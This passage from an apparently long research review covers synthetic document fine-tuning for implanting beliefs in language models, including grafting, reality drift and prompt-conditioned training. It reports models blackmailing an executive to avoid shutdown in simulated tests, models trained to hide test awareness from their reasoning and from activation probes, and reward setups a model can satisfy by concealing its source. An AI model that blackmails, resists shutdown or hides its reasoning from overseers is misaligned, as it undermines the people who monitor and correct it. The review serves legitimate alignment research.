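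After training on answers that agreed with one set of taught facts, the model readily used another set that it had never been asked about, as expected if confirming answers raise trust. But the test did not include a comparison with a skill correction trained on answers that contradicted the stored facts. The model might also use the new facts after any question-and-answer training, because it knows nothing else about Mira Telka.

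For SDF, the results suggest implanting a fact before any chat training that relies on it. The model could then base its answers on that fact, and would be less likely to learn to guess from the chats. Prereq-Tune doesn't show how well a model would retain the facts through chat training, because it freezes them during the second stage and then removes them.

### Will capable models come to distrust synthetic documents?

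If models can learn which sources deserve trust, they might learn to distrust the documents their developers wrote for them. The forum post *alignment pretraining could backfire* makes this argument about alignment pretraining, which adds synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pre-training data so that the assistant later trained from it will resemble them. The author, who calls the argument speculative, expects alignment pretraining to work for moderately capable models and to fail for models that understand their own situation well.

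Language models are good at guessing who or what wrote a text, and nothing else in the training data refers to the synthetic documents. The author cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues as evidence that a model can treat documents differently depending on their apparent quality. A capable model might then conclude that its developers had deceived it about the world. In many stories, a child discovers such a deception and turns against the parents, and the model might act like that child. The author thinks telling a model which values to have would be safer than changing its beliefs about the world.

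One commenter objects that there seems to be no evidence for this, and that a model which meets good examples early should be *less* likely to resent its later training. The commenter also cites Slocum and colleagues' finding that the sources a document cites hardly affect what a model learns. The author replies that those experiments used about 20 million tokens per fact, while alignment pretraining uses about 11 billion. The author also suggests that larger models with a more coherent picture of the world might represent more of their synthetic documents differently from real knowledge, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did with the least plausible claims.

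Another commenter doubts that a model could pick out the relevant documents. It would have to understand its situation during pre-training, which seems unlikely, or remember the documents in detail much later. By then it would have read synthetic text written for many other purposes, such as teaching it about machine learning papers. The author agrees that a model lacks this awareness during pre-training, but suggests that the assistant that emerges in post-training could use what the model learned earlier to reason about how it was made. The author also expects a model to care more about documents that make claims about the world than about those that only build its skills. The commenter and the author both support telling models what the synthetic documents are for.

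The experiments with tags give this worry only limited support. In them, the model discounted a source because the answers it was trained on contradicted that source. The model would likewise discount documents about well-behaved AI if post-training rewarded different behaviour, but it should rely on them more if post-training rewards the behaviour they describe. Implanted falsehoods are more likely to be discounted, because accurate text in later training may contradict them, and a shared document tag would make the whole set easy to recognise.

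Even then, the model would only have learned to rely less on certain documents. No experiment has shown that this leads to hostility towards the people who wrote them, and the post's author accepts that the evidence is weak. Knowing about SDF in advance did not protect the models that Slocum and colleagues tested, but those models were much less capable than the ones the post discusses.

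## Training on documents before or after chat training

The results of Liu and colleagues favour teaching a model facts before training it on chats that rely on them. Most SDF studies instead train a finished assistant on documents, because starting from a base model, which has only been pre-trained, would mean repeating post-training every time the documents change. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) test a shortcut called **grafting** and compare it with both orders.

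In **mid-training**, the base model learns from the documents and then goes through post-training. In **direct training**, the finished assistant learns from the documents. For grafting, researchers train the base model on the documents, record how its weights changed, and add that change to an assistant that already exists. (Nief and colleagues use the word for a different method, which swaps weights token by token.)

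### Adding two weight changes

Let θ_base be the weights of the base model, θ_post those of the assistant made from it, and Δ_doc the change that results from training the base model on the documents. The grafted model is

θ_graft = θ_post + Δ_doc = θ_base + Δ_doc + (θ_post − θ_base)

The term in brackets is the change that post-training made. Mid-training gives almost the same sum:

θ_mid = θ_base + Δ_doc + Δ′_post

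Here post-training starts from a model already trained on the documents, so its change Δ′_post may differ from θ_post − θ_base. The graft's error is the gap between the two. It should be small if post-training changes the weights in much the same way with or without the documents. This is plausible for a fact that never comes up in post-training, such as the existence of an invented company, but less so for a habit that post-training rewards or penalizes.

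Direct training also produces the assistant's weights plus a correction, but the correction comes from training the assistant itself. Nutter and colleagues suspect that this interferes with post-training. One possible reason is that an assistant can lower its loss on web-style documents by becoming more like a base model again, so part of the correction may undo post-training. Training a base model instead avoids this problem because it has no post-training to undo.

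### Is tavoxidine real?

Synthetic documents often mention invented companies, people and products. The trained model should treat these as real without changing how it treats other things. In **reality drift**, the model also becomes worse at telling real things from invented ones when neither is related to the documents.

To measure this, Nutter and colleagues collected about 150 names. Some belong to real things, such as Marie Curie and penicillin, and some to well-known fiction, such as Sherlock Holmes and Narnia. The rest are made up, such as tavoxidine and Orrenhaus Labs, and web searches found no match for them. The researchers gave the model prompts like "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

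b(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They adjusted the probabilities for the length of each ending and averaged b over seven wordings and several system prompts. The model's separation is its average b for real things minus its average b for made-up ones, and reality drift is how much the separation falls during training. For example, if a model's average b is 95% for real things and 10% for made-up ones, its separation is 85 points. If training raises the average for made-up things to 60%, the separation falls to 35 points, and the reality drift is 50 points.

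The other measure, **preference coherence**, concerns how consistently a model prefers some things to others. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and fitted a statistical model that gives each item a utility. From these utilities they calculated P(x ≻ y), the probability that the model prefers x to y, and then the average over all pairs of

|2 · P(x ≻ y) − 1|

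This score is 0 if every choice is 50/50 and 1 if every choice is certain. Choosing an option with probability 0.9 gives a score of 0.8. A model can still score well if its preferences change, but it scores badly if it tends to choose whichever option comes first.

Both measures matter for research on test models. If SDF leaves a model's preferences close to random, researchers can't easily tell whether its odd behaviour comes from the implanted belief or from the damage to its preferences.

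### Two models and four habits

The main experiments used documents about AI systems with one of four habits: promoting animal welfare unprompted, promoting themselves, writing code that passes tests by hard-coding the answers, and being especially optimistic with users who say they are safety researchers at Anthropic. Each model responded to 200 prompts, and a grading model answered six yes-or-no questions about each response to measure how strongly the model showed the habit. The table gives scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the four habits.

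| Model | Names from the documents believed real | Real vs made-up | Real vs fictional | Preference coherence | General ability | Habit shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 25.1 | 87.4 | 84.8 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 24.5 |
| Direct training | 95.1 | 31.4 | 38.6 | 33.4 | 75.1 | 60.9 |
| Graft | 98.1 | 69.7 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 77.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 38.5 | 78.0 | 86.5 | 84.8 | 78.6 | 27.2 |
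| Direct training | 94.8 | 22.6 | 50.3 | 41.6 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Graft | 97.8 | 66.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 | 72.8 | 42.5 |

Grafting implanted belief in the documents' own inventions at least as well as direct training did, and it avoided much of the drift toward treating other made-up names as real (68% in Qwen and 78% in Llama). This drift affected even famous fiction. Qwen gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before training, 55% after direct training and 25% after grafting. Nutter and colleagues repeated the Qwen training for one habit with three random seeds, and each time grafting beat direct training at separating real from made-up names by 37 to 44 points.

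Truth probes trained on unrelated statements also separated real names from made-up ones less well, but for a different reason. In Qwen, the separation fell from 30.0 points to 9.7 after direct training and to 18.6 after grafting. The drop after direct training came mostly from real names, whose average fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up names rose only from 45% to 50%. So direct training clearly weakens the model's distinction between real and invented things, but its answers support the idea that it takes invented things to be real more than its activations do.

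Grafting helped less with general ability. Llama lost about 6 points with either method. In Qwen, the grafted model did slightly better at first, but after a later round of training on conversations it had lost 10.8 points, compared with 9.1 for the directly trained model. The grafted model lost more mainly because it had become worse at following instructions about things like length and format.

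These models learned from documents without a document tag, the marker that keeps a model from bringing up an implanted fact too readily. Adding the tag removed much of the drift. In Qwen, average belief in made-up names fell from 58.8% to 27.7% with direct training and from 23.2% to 9.7% with grafting, so direct training with the tag did about as well on this measure as grafting without it. But the tag also lowered the score for showing the habit, by 12.8 points with direct training and 9.6 with grafting. This drop may not matter to a researcher who only wants the model to know a fact, but it does matter when the model is supposed to act on it.

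### Accepted but not acted on

The grafted Llama model accepted the names from the documents 97.8% of the time, slightly more often than the directly trained model. But it showed the habit far less, scoring 42.5 compared with 74.6 for the directly trained model. The untrained model scored 27.2, so grafting changed behaviour only about a third as much as direct training did. The gap in behaviour between the two methods was much smaller in Qwen.

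A model can accept that a company in the documents exists without acting like the AI system the documents describe. It can learn both from the documents, but to act like the AI system, it must also apply what it has read to its own answers.

The later round of training on conversations narrowed the gap in Llama from 32.1 points to 2.1 and put the Qwen graft 2.4 points ahead. Some of the conversations contained the habit, so the models may have learned it again from them, or the conversations may have helped the models use what they had already learned from the documents. Comparing these models with an assistant trained only on the conversations would help distinguish the two explanations. After this round, the grafted models still believed in made-up names 10 to 35 points less than the directly trained ones.

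The gap also makes the Llama results harder to interpret. Nutter and colleagues acknowledge that models that show a trained behaviour more strongly are often more damaged, so the Llama graft may drift less partly because it learned the behaviour less well.

Their experiment with false facts addresses this problem. They trained Qwen3-14B on five of the claims Mayne and colleagues had invented, and saved copies of the directly trained model during training. They then compared the graft with the earliest copy that believed the claims about as strongly.

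| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claims | Preference coherence | Real vs made-up | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.8 | 65.3 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| Graft | 81.8 | 60.1 | 80.5 | 78.1 |
| Direct training, stopped early | 84.2 | 33.1 | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| Direct training, complete | 92.8 | 30.6 | 67.4 | 63.6 |

When the graft and direct training produced nearly equal belief, the graft kept almost all of the model's general ability and most of its coherence. Stopping direct training early helped very little, so most of the damage must happen near the start.

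### Comparison with a model that was really mid-trained

A graft that does less damage may still not resemble a mid-trained model. To test the resemblance, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B's base model on the documents about animal welfare, mixed with an equal amount of web text, and then post-trained it on 200,000 examples of chat, science and programming. They also trained a control model on web text alone and gave it the same post-training. They then made two more models from the control, one by direct training and one by grafting. For the graft, they took the weights of the base model trained on both the documents and web text, subtracted the weights of the base model trained only on web text, and added the difference to the control model.

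| Model | Habit shown | Preference coherence | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 29 | 18 | 82% |
| Mid-trained | 46 | 16 | 92% |
| Direct training | 66 | 11 | 3% |
| Graft | 72 | 14 | 65% |

All three models trained on the documents gave the names in those documents a 94–95% chance of being real, compared with 53% for the control. The mid-trained model had almost no reality drift, which suggests that the drift is a side effect of the shortcuts, not of the documents. The graft avoided only about a third of the drift from direct training, a much smaller share than in the earlier experiments. Direct training also destroyed the model's ability to solve school mathematics problems. Lower learning rates reduced this loss but also weakened the habit.

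The graft is closer to the mid-trained model in coherence and mathematics, but it shows the habit far too strongly. The mid-trained model was trained on 200,000 examples of ordinary assistant behaviour after the documents, which probably weakened the habit. The graft adds the full effect of the documents to an assistant whose post-training could not weaken it.

This was even clearer in a much larger model, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, which Cho and colleagues had mid-trained on documents about an AI's values. One of their tests gives the model an opportunity for blackmail in a simulated task. Before chat training, the mid-trained model never blackmailed anyone, while a control without the documents did so in 19% of runs. Nutter and colleagues then tested the later versions and added a graft of their own.

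| Blackmail rate | After supervised chat training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 37% | 45% |
| Mid-trained | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| Graft | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Judging by the graft, the documents would nearly eliminate blackmail, but most of that benefit disappeared when training was done in the real order. Nutter and colleagues recommend grafting to check the direction of a dataset's effect before adding the dataset to mid-training. That is a reasonable use, but these results give no reason to trust grafting for the size of the effect.

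### Which version of the model to train

The Allen Institute for AI has published versions of its OLMo 3 models from each stage of training, so researchers can test whether a graft has to come from before post-training. For the 32B model, Nutter and colleagues learned one correction just before post-training and others after supervised chat training, after preference training and at the end of post-training. They then added each correction to every other version on the same branch of post-training.

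Only the correction learned before post-training left the final instruction-following model largely undamaged. The model's preference coherence was 61.3 without a correction, 63.4 with this one, and between 31.9 and 44.2 with the others. Its separation of real from made-up names fell from 72.1 points to 69.5 with the early correction, and to between 41.8 and 48.7 with the others. A correction learned after supervised chat training did the usual harm when added to the final model, so learning a correction on one version and using it on another isn't enough to prevent the damage. The early correction again produced a weaker habit than direct training, with a score of 42.4 against 57.0.

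A correction can also come too early in training. The model card *Graft organisms* describes similar experiments on the 7B version of OLMo 3. A correction learned at the end of the main pre-training stage, before OLMo's own mid-training, had essentially no effect on the finished assistant. One learned after supervised chat training worked as well as direct training. On the 32B model, a correction learned during mid-training also matched direct training, and it preserved general ability better. Each experiment used a single random seed, and some are preliminary, but they suggest that the best time for a correction is late in base-model training, just before the model first trains on chats.

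Nutter and colleagues also tried the animal welfare documents on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. Direct training lowered its coherence score from 67.7 to 56.8. The graft scored 63.4 and produced the habit about as strongly as direct training did, but it avoided only 37% of the reality drift. This single run with one habit shows that the method can work in a large model, but not how large the benefit usually is.

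Training on chats transferred less easily. When the researchers trained a model directly on conversations containing bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers to 15.0% of unrelated questions. A graft of the same training at normal strength produced almost none. At three times that strength, the rate was 15.8%, and the answers were still mostly coherent. The researchers also saw this difference between direct training and grafting with other chat datasets, but not with documents. One reading is that what a model learns from documents depends little on post-training, while what it learns about how to answer users depends heavily on which version of the assistant was trained.

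### Traces and broken endings

Direct training also leaves the traces in activations that Slocum and colleagues found. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests how much an investigator could learn from these traces. For a small model trained on the cake claim, the words the researchers derived from the average activation difference included "Culinary" and the Korean word for science.

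A version of GPT-5 then tried to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on, 20 of which had been trained through SDF. When it had these words, some text generated by adding the difference to the model's activations, and five questions to ask the model, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. With 50 questions but no activation evidence, it did so in 39%. The traces were still readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned assistant with its base model, even though that difference also includes all the changes from post-training. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

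The traces seem to come from overfitting to a single subject. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss with a constant bias toward baking. When the researchers removed the shared difference from the activations, the loss on the synthetic documents rose. The loss on web text fell in two of three models, so the bias had been making their predictions worse there. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the investigating model could usually no longer identify the subject. But in a small Llama model, the extra text also weakened belief in the false facts. Because overfitting depends on the training text, a graft learned only from synthetic documents would probably carry similar traces.

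Some models also sometimes fail to end a response. After a normal answer, they continue with random tokens or text that resembles a web page. In one series of SDF experiments, this happened in 2% to 10% of responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and almost never in Kimi K2.5. Synthetic documents have no conversational turns, so training on them may make a model less reliable at producing the token that ends its turn. However, adding that token to the end of each document didn't solve the problem. The trained models also did worse on standard tests of general knowledge and instruction following. Researchers outside OpenAI can't use grafting with gpt-oss, because OpenAI never released a base version of it.

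### What survives a long round of chat training

Grafting can't show what later training does to a belief learned from documents, because it adds the belief after that training is over. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Nemotron 3 Super 120B first on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents and the same amount of its original pre-training text, then on 200,000 ordinary conversations.

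The documents described a special mode, named by a token that the researchers added to the model's vocabulary. According to the documents, AI systems may misbehave in this mode so that researchers can study them, but they behave well outside it. None of the 200,000 conversations mentioned the mode. The researchers then trained the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt saying that the model was in this mode. They hoped that the model would connect the bad advice with the mode and behave well elsewhere.

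When O'Brien and colleagues tested the model without the token, it gave bad advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model with the same chat training but no documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. They report no catastrophic loss of general ability. So what the model learned from the documents survived the conversations and changed how it generalised from later training. This is indirect evidence of belief, because the test measures how the model behaves, not whether it believes the mode is real.

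Documents about a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking also reduced misalignment, though by less, so only part of the effect came from what the documents said about safety. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of bad advice to 51%, even without the special token. A simpler method, inoculation prompting, did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests.

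More documents did not always help. In a separate series of runs, 300 million tokens gave the best result, 26% bad advice, compared with 38% for 1.8 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that negation neglect may be the cause. Each document shows an AI misbehaving and says that it does so only in the special mode, and with more documents the model may learn the misbehaviour better than the condition. The settings also did not carry over well to other sizes of the same model. The method was not consistently effective at 30 billion parameters and had mixed results at 550 billion.

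A small amount of later chat data can also change a model's behavior without changing its answers about what it learned. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about an invented trading world to teach it a charter for choosing ships' crews. After ordinary chat training, they trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

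They then repeated the last stage, but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation it could still recall the charter's clauses, and it expressed a preference for following the rules over making a profit about as often as before.

Baines and colleagues saw a similar result when they grafted the charter documents onto a Gemma model and used reinforcement learning instead of example answers. The rewarded choices were again consistent with both motives. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted charter phrases it had seen only in the documents, but still chose the more profitable crew.

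## Making a model treat any fact in its prompt as known

With grafting, researchers don't have to repeat post-training, but they still need new documents and a new training run for each set of facts. Writing a false fact into the system prompt takes almost no effort, but the prompted models that Slocum and colleagues tested often dropped the claim when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger looked for a method that takes as little effort as a prompt and instills beliefs as deeply as SDF. In their method, which they call **prompt-conditioned SDF**, they trained one model on documents about many facts, with each document preceded by its fact, and then prompted it with facts it had never seen.

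### What a training row contains

Each training example, or row, starts with a system prompt that holds a single fact in a marked field. A document that treats the fact as true follows, with no user message in between. In one row, the field states that the Juno mission found in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared. The document is a post titled "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot", whose author is sad that textbooks now describe the spot in the past tense. The loss covers only the 187 tokens of the post, not the 45 tokens of the system prompt.

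The model can predict much of this post by reading the field, so storing facts about Jupiter in its weights would do little to lower the loss further. Learning to write as if the field were true, whatever it contains, lowers the loss on every row. The same effect probably kept a claim out of the weights when Mayne and colleagues described it in the user's message, but here that is the aim. Sutradhar and Roger therefore chose a learning rate at which training raised belief in a false fact only when the fact was in the field. Rates two and four times as high also raised belief without the field.

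Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 10,000 false facts for the project, in the same four classes as in the cake study. The main model, Qwen3-8B, trained on 1,025 of them, with nearly 500 documents for each fact. Some document rows contained true facts instead, so that the model would not learn to associate the field with falsehood.

Chat rows made up about 6% of the data. Each paired an ordinary instruction with the original model's answer, and the prompt had no field, an empty field, or a fact unrelated to the question. These rows preserve the model's normal behaviour when it has no fact to use, and teach it not to mention an irrelevant one. The loss on these rows covers only the assistant's answer, including the token that ends it, so that the model learns to stop. When the researchers trained on documents alone, the effect leaked into prompts without the field, with a measured leakage of 0.56,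 compared with 0.10 for ordinary SDF models.

Training on short questions with answers that agree with the false fact did not help. These examples contain no reasoning, so the model never learned to reason about a fact without mentioning where it had read it.

### More facts or more documents

A response counts towards the **belief rate** only if the model asserts the false fact as its own knowledge, rather than attributing it with a phrase like "the provided facts state that...". A grading model reads both the answer and the reasoning before it, and fails any response that names the field or the system prompt as the source of the fact. The original Qwen3-8B scores close to zero on most tests because it almost always names the source when it goes along with the fact.

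On simple questions about unseen facts, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of facts. The rates after training may include some answers that cite the prompt, because an appendix gives lower rates for answers that don't cite it, 0.54 at 100 facts and 0.76 at 4,000.

Each fact in this experiment came with 100 documents, so adding facts also added text. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the number of facts at 40 and varied the number of documents per fact. The share of answers that used an unseen fact without citing the prompt was 0.21 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Training on 20,000 documents about 40 facts raised this share less than training on 10,000 documents about 100 facts, which suggests that the variety of facts matters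 more than the amount of text. The two experiments used different test facts, but the original model scored about the same on both.

The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which may have made them easier. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, such as the claim that Kuching (a city in Malaysia) is a province of Taiwan, the rate without citing also rose with more training facts, from only about 0.16 after 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

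The results were less encouraging for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It acted on about 90% of the facts after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt never exceeded 20%. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that most of this model's apparent belief is obedience to the field. They also expect belief to be harder to install in more capable models, which have learned more and may be better at detecting facts that conflict with it.

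### Comparison with SDF on a single fact

For comparison, the researchers trained 25 models with ordinary SDF, each on 10,000 documents about one fact. That is a quarter of the usual number, though Slocum and colleagues found that 10,000 was enough for most plausible facts.

The prompt-conditioned model nearly matched these models on Fermi estimates and on questions about what follows from a fact, except for facts dated after the knowledge cutoff. In downstream tasks, such as debugging code whose correct fix depends on the fact, it cited the prompt far more often than they did.

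Judging by the printed examples, the Fermi estimates were easier than those in the cake study. In one, a field states that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the model must estimate roughly how high Canada's capital is. Another only requires subtracting two founding dates. Getting from oven temperature to a bakery's maintenance budget, as in the cake study, takes several more steps, so a high score on these easier questions is weaker evidence that the model has connected the fact to the rest of what it knows.

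Facts dated after the cutoff were among the easiest to implant through ordinary SDF, but the prompt-conditioned model did worse than SDF on them in every test. The model has no other information about such events, so it attributes the fact to the prompt.

Ordinary SDF models also kept to the false fact more often than prompt-conditioned models when questions challenged it, in every class. Some of these questions assumed the truth. In one example, a field stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user mentioned that Apple's own history page gives Cupertino and 1976. A prompt-conditioned version of another small model, OLMo-2-7B, kept to the false fact here, explaining the discrepancy as the result of a rebranding in 2006.

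In the push-back test, the user twice tells the model that it is wrong, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative references. The original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the prompt-conditioned model and a higher share for the ordinary SDF models. Prompt-conditioned SDF therefore produces beliefs that withstand push-back much better than those produced by prompting, though not as well as those produced by training on the fact itself. But it causes less reality drift than ordinary SDF.

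### Rewarding silence about the source

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt. Each training prompt had a false fact in the field and a question about it. The model wrote eight responses, and a grading model scored each 1 or 0. A response scored 1 only if it treated the fact as true and never named the field or the system prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. Training then made responses that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The researchers also mixed in ordinary instructions, for which they rewarded the model for matching the original model's answer.

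After reinforcement learning, the model also cited the prompt less on other kinds of question, though still more than ordinary SDF models did in downstream tasks. It also handled facts in an unfamiliar format better. Before reinforcement learning, the rate at which the model believed the fact without citing the prompt fell from 0.77 to about 0.4 when the field held a news article or policy document instead of a sentence. Afterwards, the rate stayed at 0.69 or above.

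A model can earn the reward by learning to treat the fact as something it knows, or by learning not to say where it read it. The belief rate uses the same criterion as the reward, so a higher rate doesn't show which one the model learned. Sutradhar and Roger raise this problem, and say that training against one of their measures makes the results harder to trust.

Their failed runs show how easily a model can satisfy such a reward. At a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 but almost stopped writing reasoning, which left it little room to mention its source there. The final setup avoided this collapse, but the incentive to hide the source remained.

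Tests that the reward did not target directly gave mixed results. In the push-back test, the model held on to the fact in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. On questions that took the truth for granted, it did slightly worse than before.

### Looking for the word "false"

Because the answers had become hard to interpret, the researchers also examined the model's activations. They used the **Jacobian lens**, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced as a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may not say. For the running vector h at layer ℓ, the lens computes

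J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, averaged over many texts. W_U is the model's matrix that converts a final-layer vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Applying both to a vector from layer ℓ gives a ranked list of the words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the lens can show "fake" or "fictional" although the model never writes that it might be in a test.

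Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were words like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count in the middle layers just after the model has read the fact.

| Model | Fact in the field | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it learned | 0.006 |
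| Ordinary SDF | False facts other models learned | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

Unlike the original model, the prompt-conditioned model shows almost no sign of registering false facts as false. The counts were also low while it wrote its answers. They were already low before reinforcement learning began, so the penalty for citing the prompt can't be the cause. The lens seems to have still worked after training, since fitting a new one to each trained model gave much the same result.

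A model could have a low count without believing what the field says. To continue a training document, the model only has to follow the field, and it may have stopped checking whether the field is true. One control test gives some support for this reading. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without the field, the count was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. Training had made the models less likely to register falsehoods in their prompts generally.

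Before reinforcement learning, the lens also failed to predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model would give up under push-back. The correlation between a fact's count of falsity words and how often the model held on to it was 0.03, and the model gave way in more than half of the conversations even though the counts were low. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model gave up facts with more falsity words somewhat more often.

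Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens can miss concepts with no single-token name, and well-practised computations may bypass what it reads. They studied large production models and don't know how well their findings apply to small ones. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B, though some individual experiments failed. He thinks the lens is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

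A negative result from the Jacobian lens is also weak evidence that a thought is absent if training has discouraged the model from expressing it. An independent study, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), used SDF to teach Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to an answer whenever it believed it was being tested. The researchers then trained it not to mention tests or the sign in its reasoning. They used the sign to identify which prompts the model had recognised as tests, and checked whether other methods could detect this from its activations. None of 22 readouts from the lens did so reliably, and neither did truth-probe-style classifiers trained to detect test awareness. Recognising a test is different from judging a fact false, however, and the lens clearly could detect the latter in the original Qwen3-8B.

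### Facts in a blackmail scenario

Sutradhar and Roger hoped that auditors could use the field to change what a model believes about its situation and see how it acts. They tried this in a simulated office where the model, an email assistant called Alex, learns from its inbox that an executive will shut it down at 5pm and is having an affair. Qwen3-8B almost never blackmailed the executive, so the results come from Qwen3.6-27B after prompt-conditioned SDF and reinforcement learning.

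One fact said that the mailbox was a live corporate account, which should make blackmail more common if the model holds back because it suspects a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with this fact in the field, 13 with the same text elsewhere in the system prompt, and 13 with no such text. Giving Alex the goal of putting results over ethics had an effect only as an ordinary instruction. Blackmail rose from 11 of 60 runs without the goal to 23 with it elsewhere in the system prompt, but only to 14 with it in the field.

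The researchers think the results were negative because small models often already act as if they believe an ordinary test prompt. This fits the live mailbox experiment, where the model said the scenario was a test in only 5 of 120 runs even with no added fact, so the field had little suspicion to remove. It is a weaker explanation for why the ordinary prompt worked better for goals. The wording may have contributed to that result, since the system prompt used "Your primary goal" and the field used "Alex's primary goal".

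Training also changed the model's behavior when no fact was added. The untrained Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed the executive in 121 of 240 runs, and the trained one did so in 33. An auditor who used the trained model to study the original would therefore underestimate how often the original blackmails, whatever the field contained.

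## Documents about a model's values, followed by chat demonstrations

Most of the documents so far make claims about the world, such as the right oven temperature for a cake. Researchers can also write documents that describe how an AI model behaves and why, hoping that a model trained on them will behave the same way. This doesn't always work. The grafted Llama model that Nutter and colleagues tested believed that the companies in its documents existed, but it often didn't act like the AI systems those documents described.

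In four studies, researchers combined documents about a model's values with chats in which the assistant acts as the documents describe. The main result of each study fits the idea that the documents explain the behaviour and the chats teach the model that this explanation applies to its own answers. If this is right, chats that demonstrate a few cases should also bring out behaviour that only the documents describe, and training on both should have more effect than training on either alone.

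### One set of chats, two sets of values

An assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie may value affordable things or American things, or the preference may be only about cheese. Chats that express the preference are consistent with all three explanations. Li and colleagues used this ambiguity to test **model spec midtraining**, their name for mid-training on documents about a model's guidelines. OpenAI calls its guidelines a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

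The researchers wrote two sets of guidelines that call for the same cheese preferences, one based on affordability and the other on support for America. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about the affordability guidelines and another on documents about the pro-America ones. They then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese.

When Li and colleagues asked about other subjects, the affordability copy consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The pro-America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers plot the scores, averaged over four training runs, but do not list the numbers.

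Because the chats were identical, the documents must have caused the difference. The cheese chats also contributed, since copies trained on the documents and general chats, but not the cheese chats, showed the values less.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with six open models and measured how much the combination adds beyond its parts:

I = T(both) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

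T is how strongly the model shows the value. Suppose T is 0.50 with neither kind of training, 0.55 with only the documents, 0.60 with only the chats, and 0.75 with both. If the separate gains of 0.05 and 0.10 simply added up, T would be 0.65 with both. It is 0.10 higher than that, and this difference is I.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
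| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve values are clearly above zero, and Gemma's pro-America value is marginally so. The other five could be due to chance, and every value comes from a single training run. Llama, the family that Li and colleagues used, had the largest value for the pro-America documents but a value near zero for the affordability documents. A value near zero means that the documents and the chats didn't strengthen each other, though the documents may still have had an effect on their own. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effects at this scale are small and inconsistent.

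### Forty-seven errors rehearsed, five left out

After the cheese chats, a model has to extend one preference to new subjects. An earlier study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), tested whether training a model on chats about most of the items in a long list would lead it to act on the remaining items too. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden aim for teams of auditors to look for. The aim was to please **reward models**, which imitate human ratings and score an assistant's answers during reinforcement learning.

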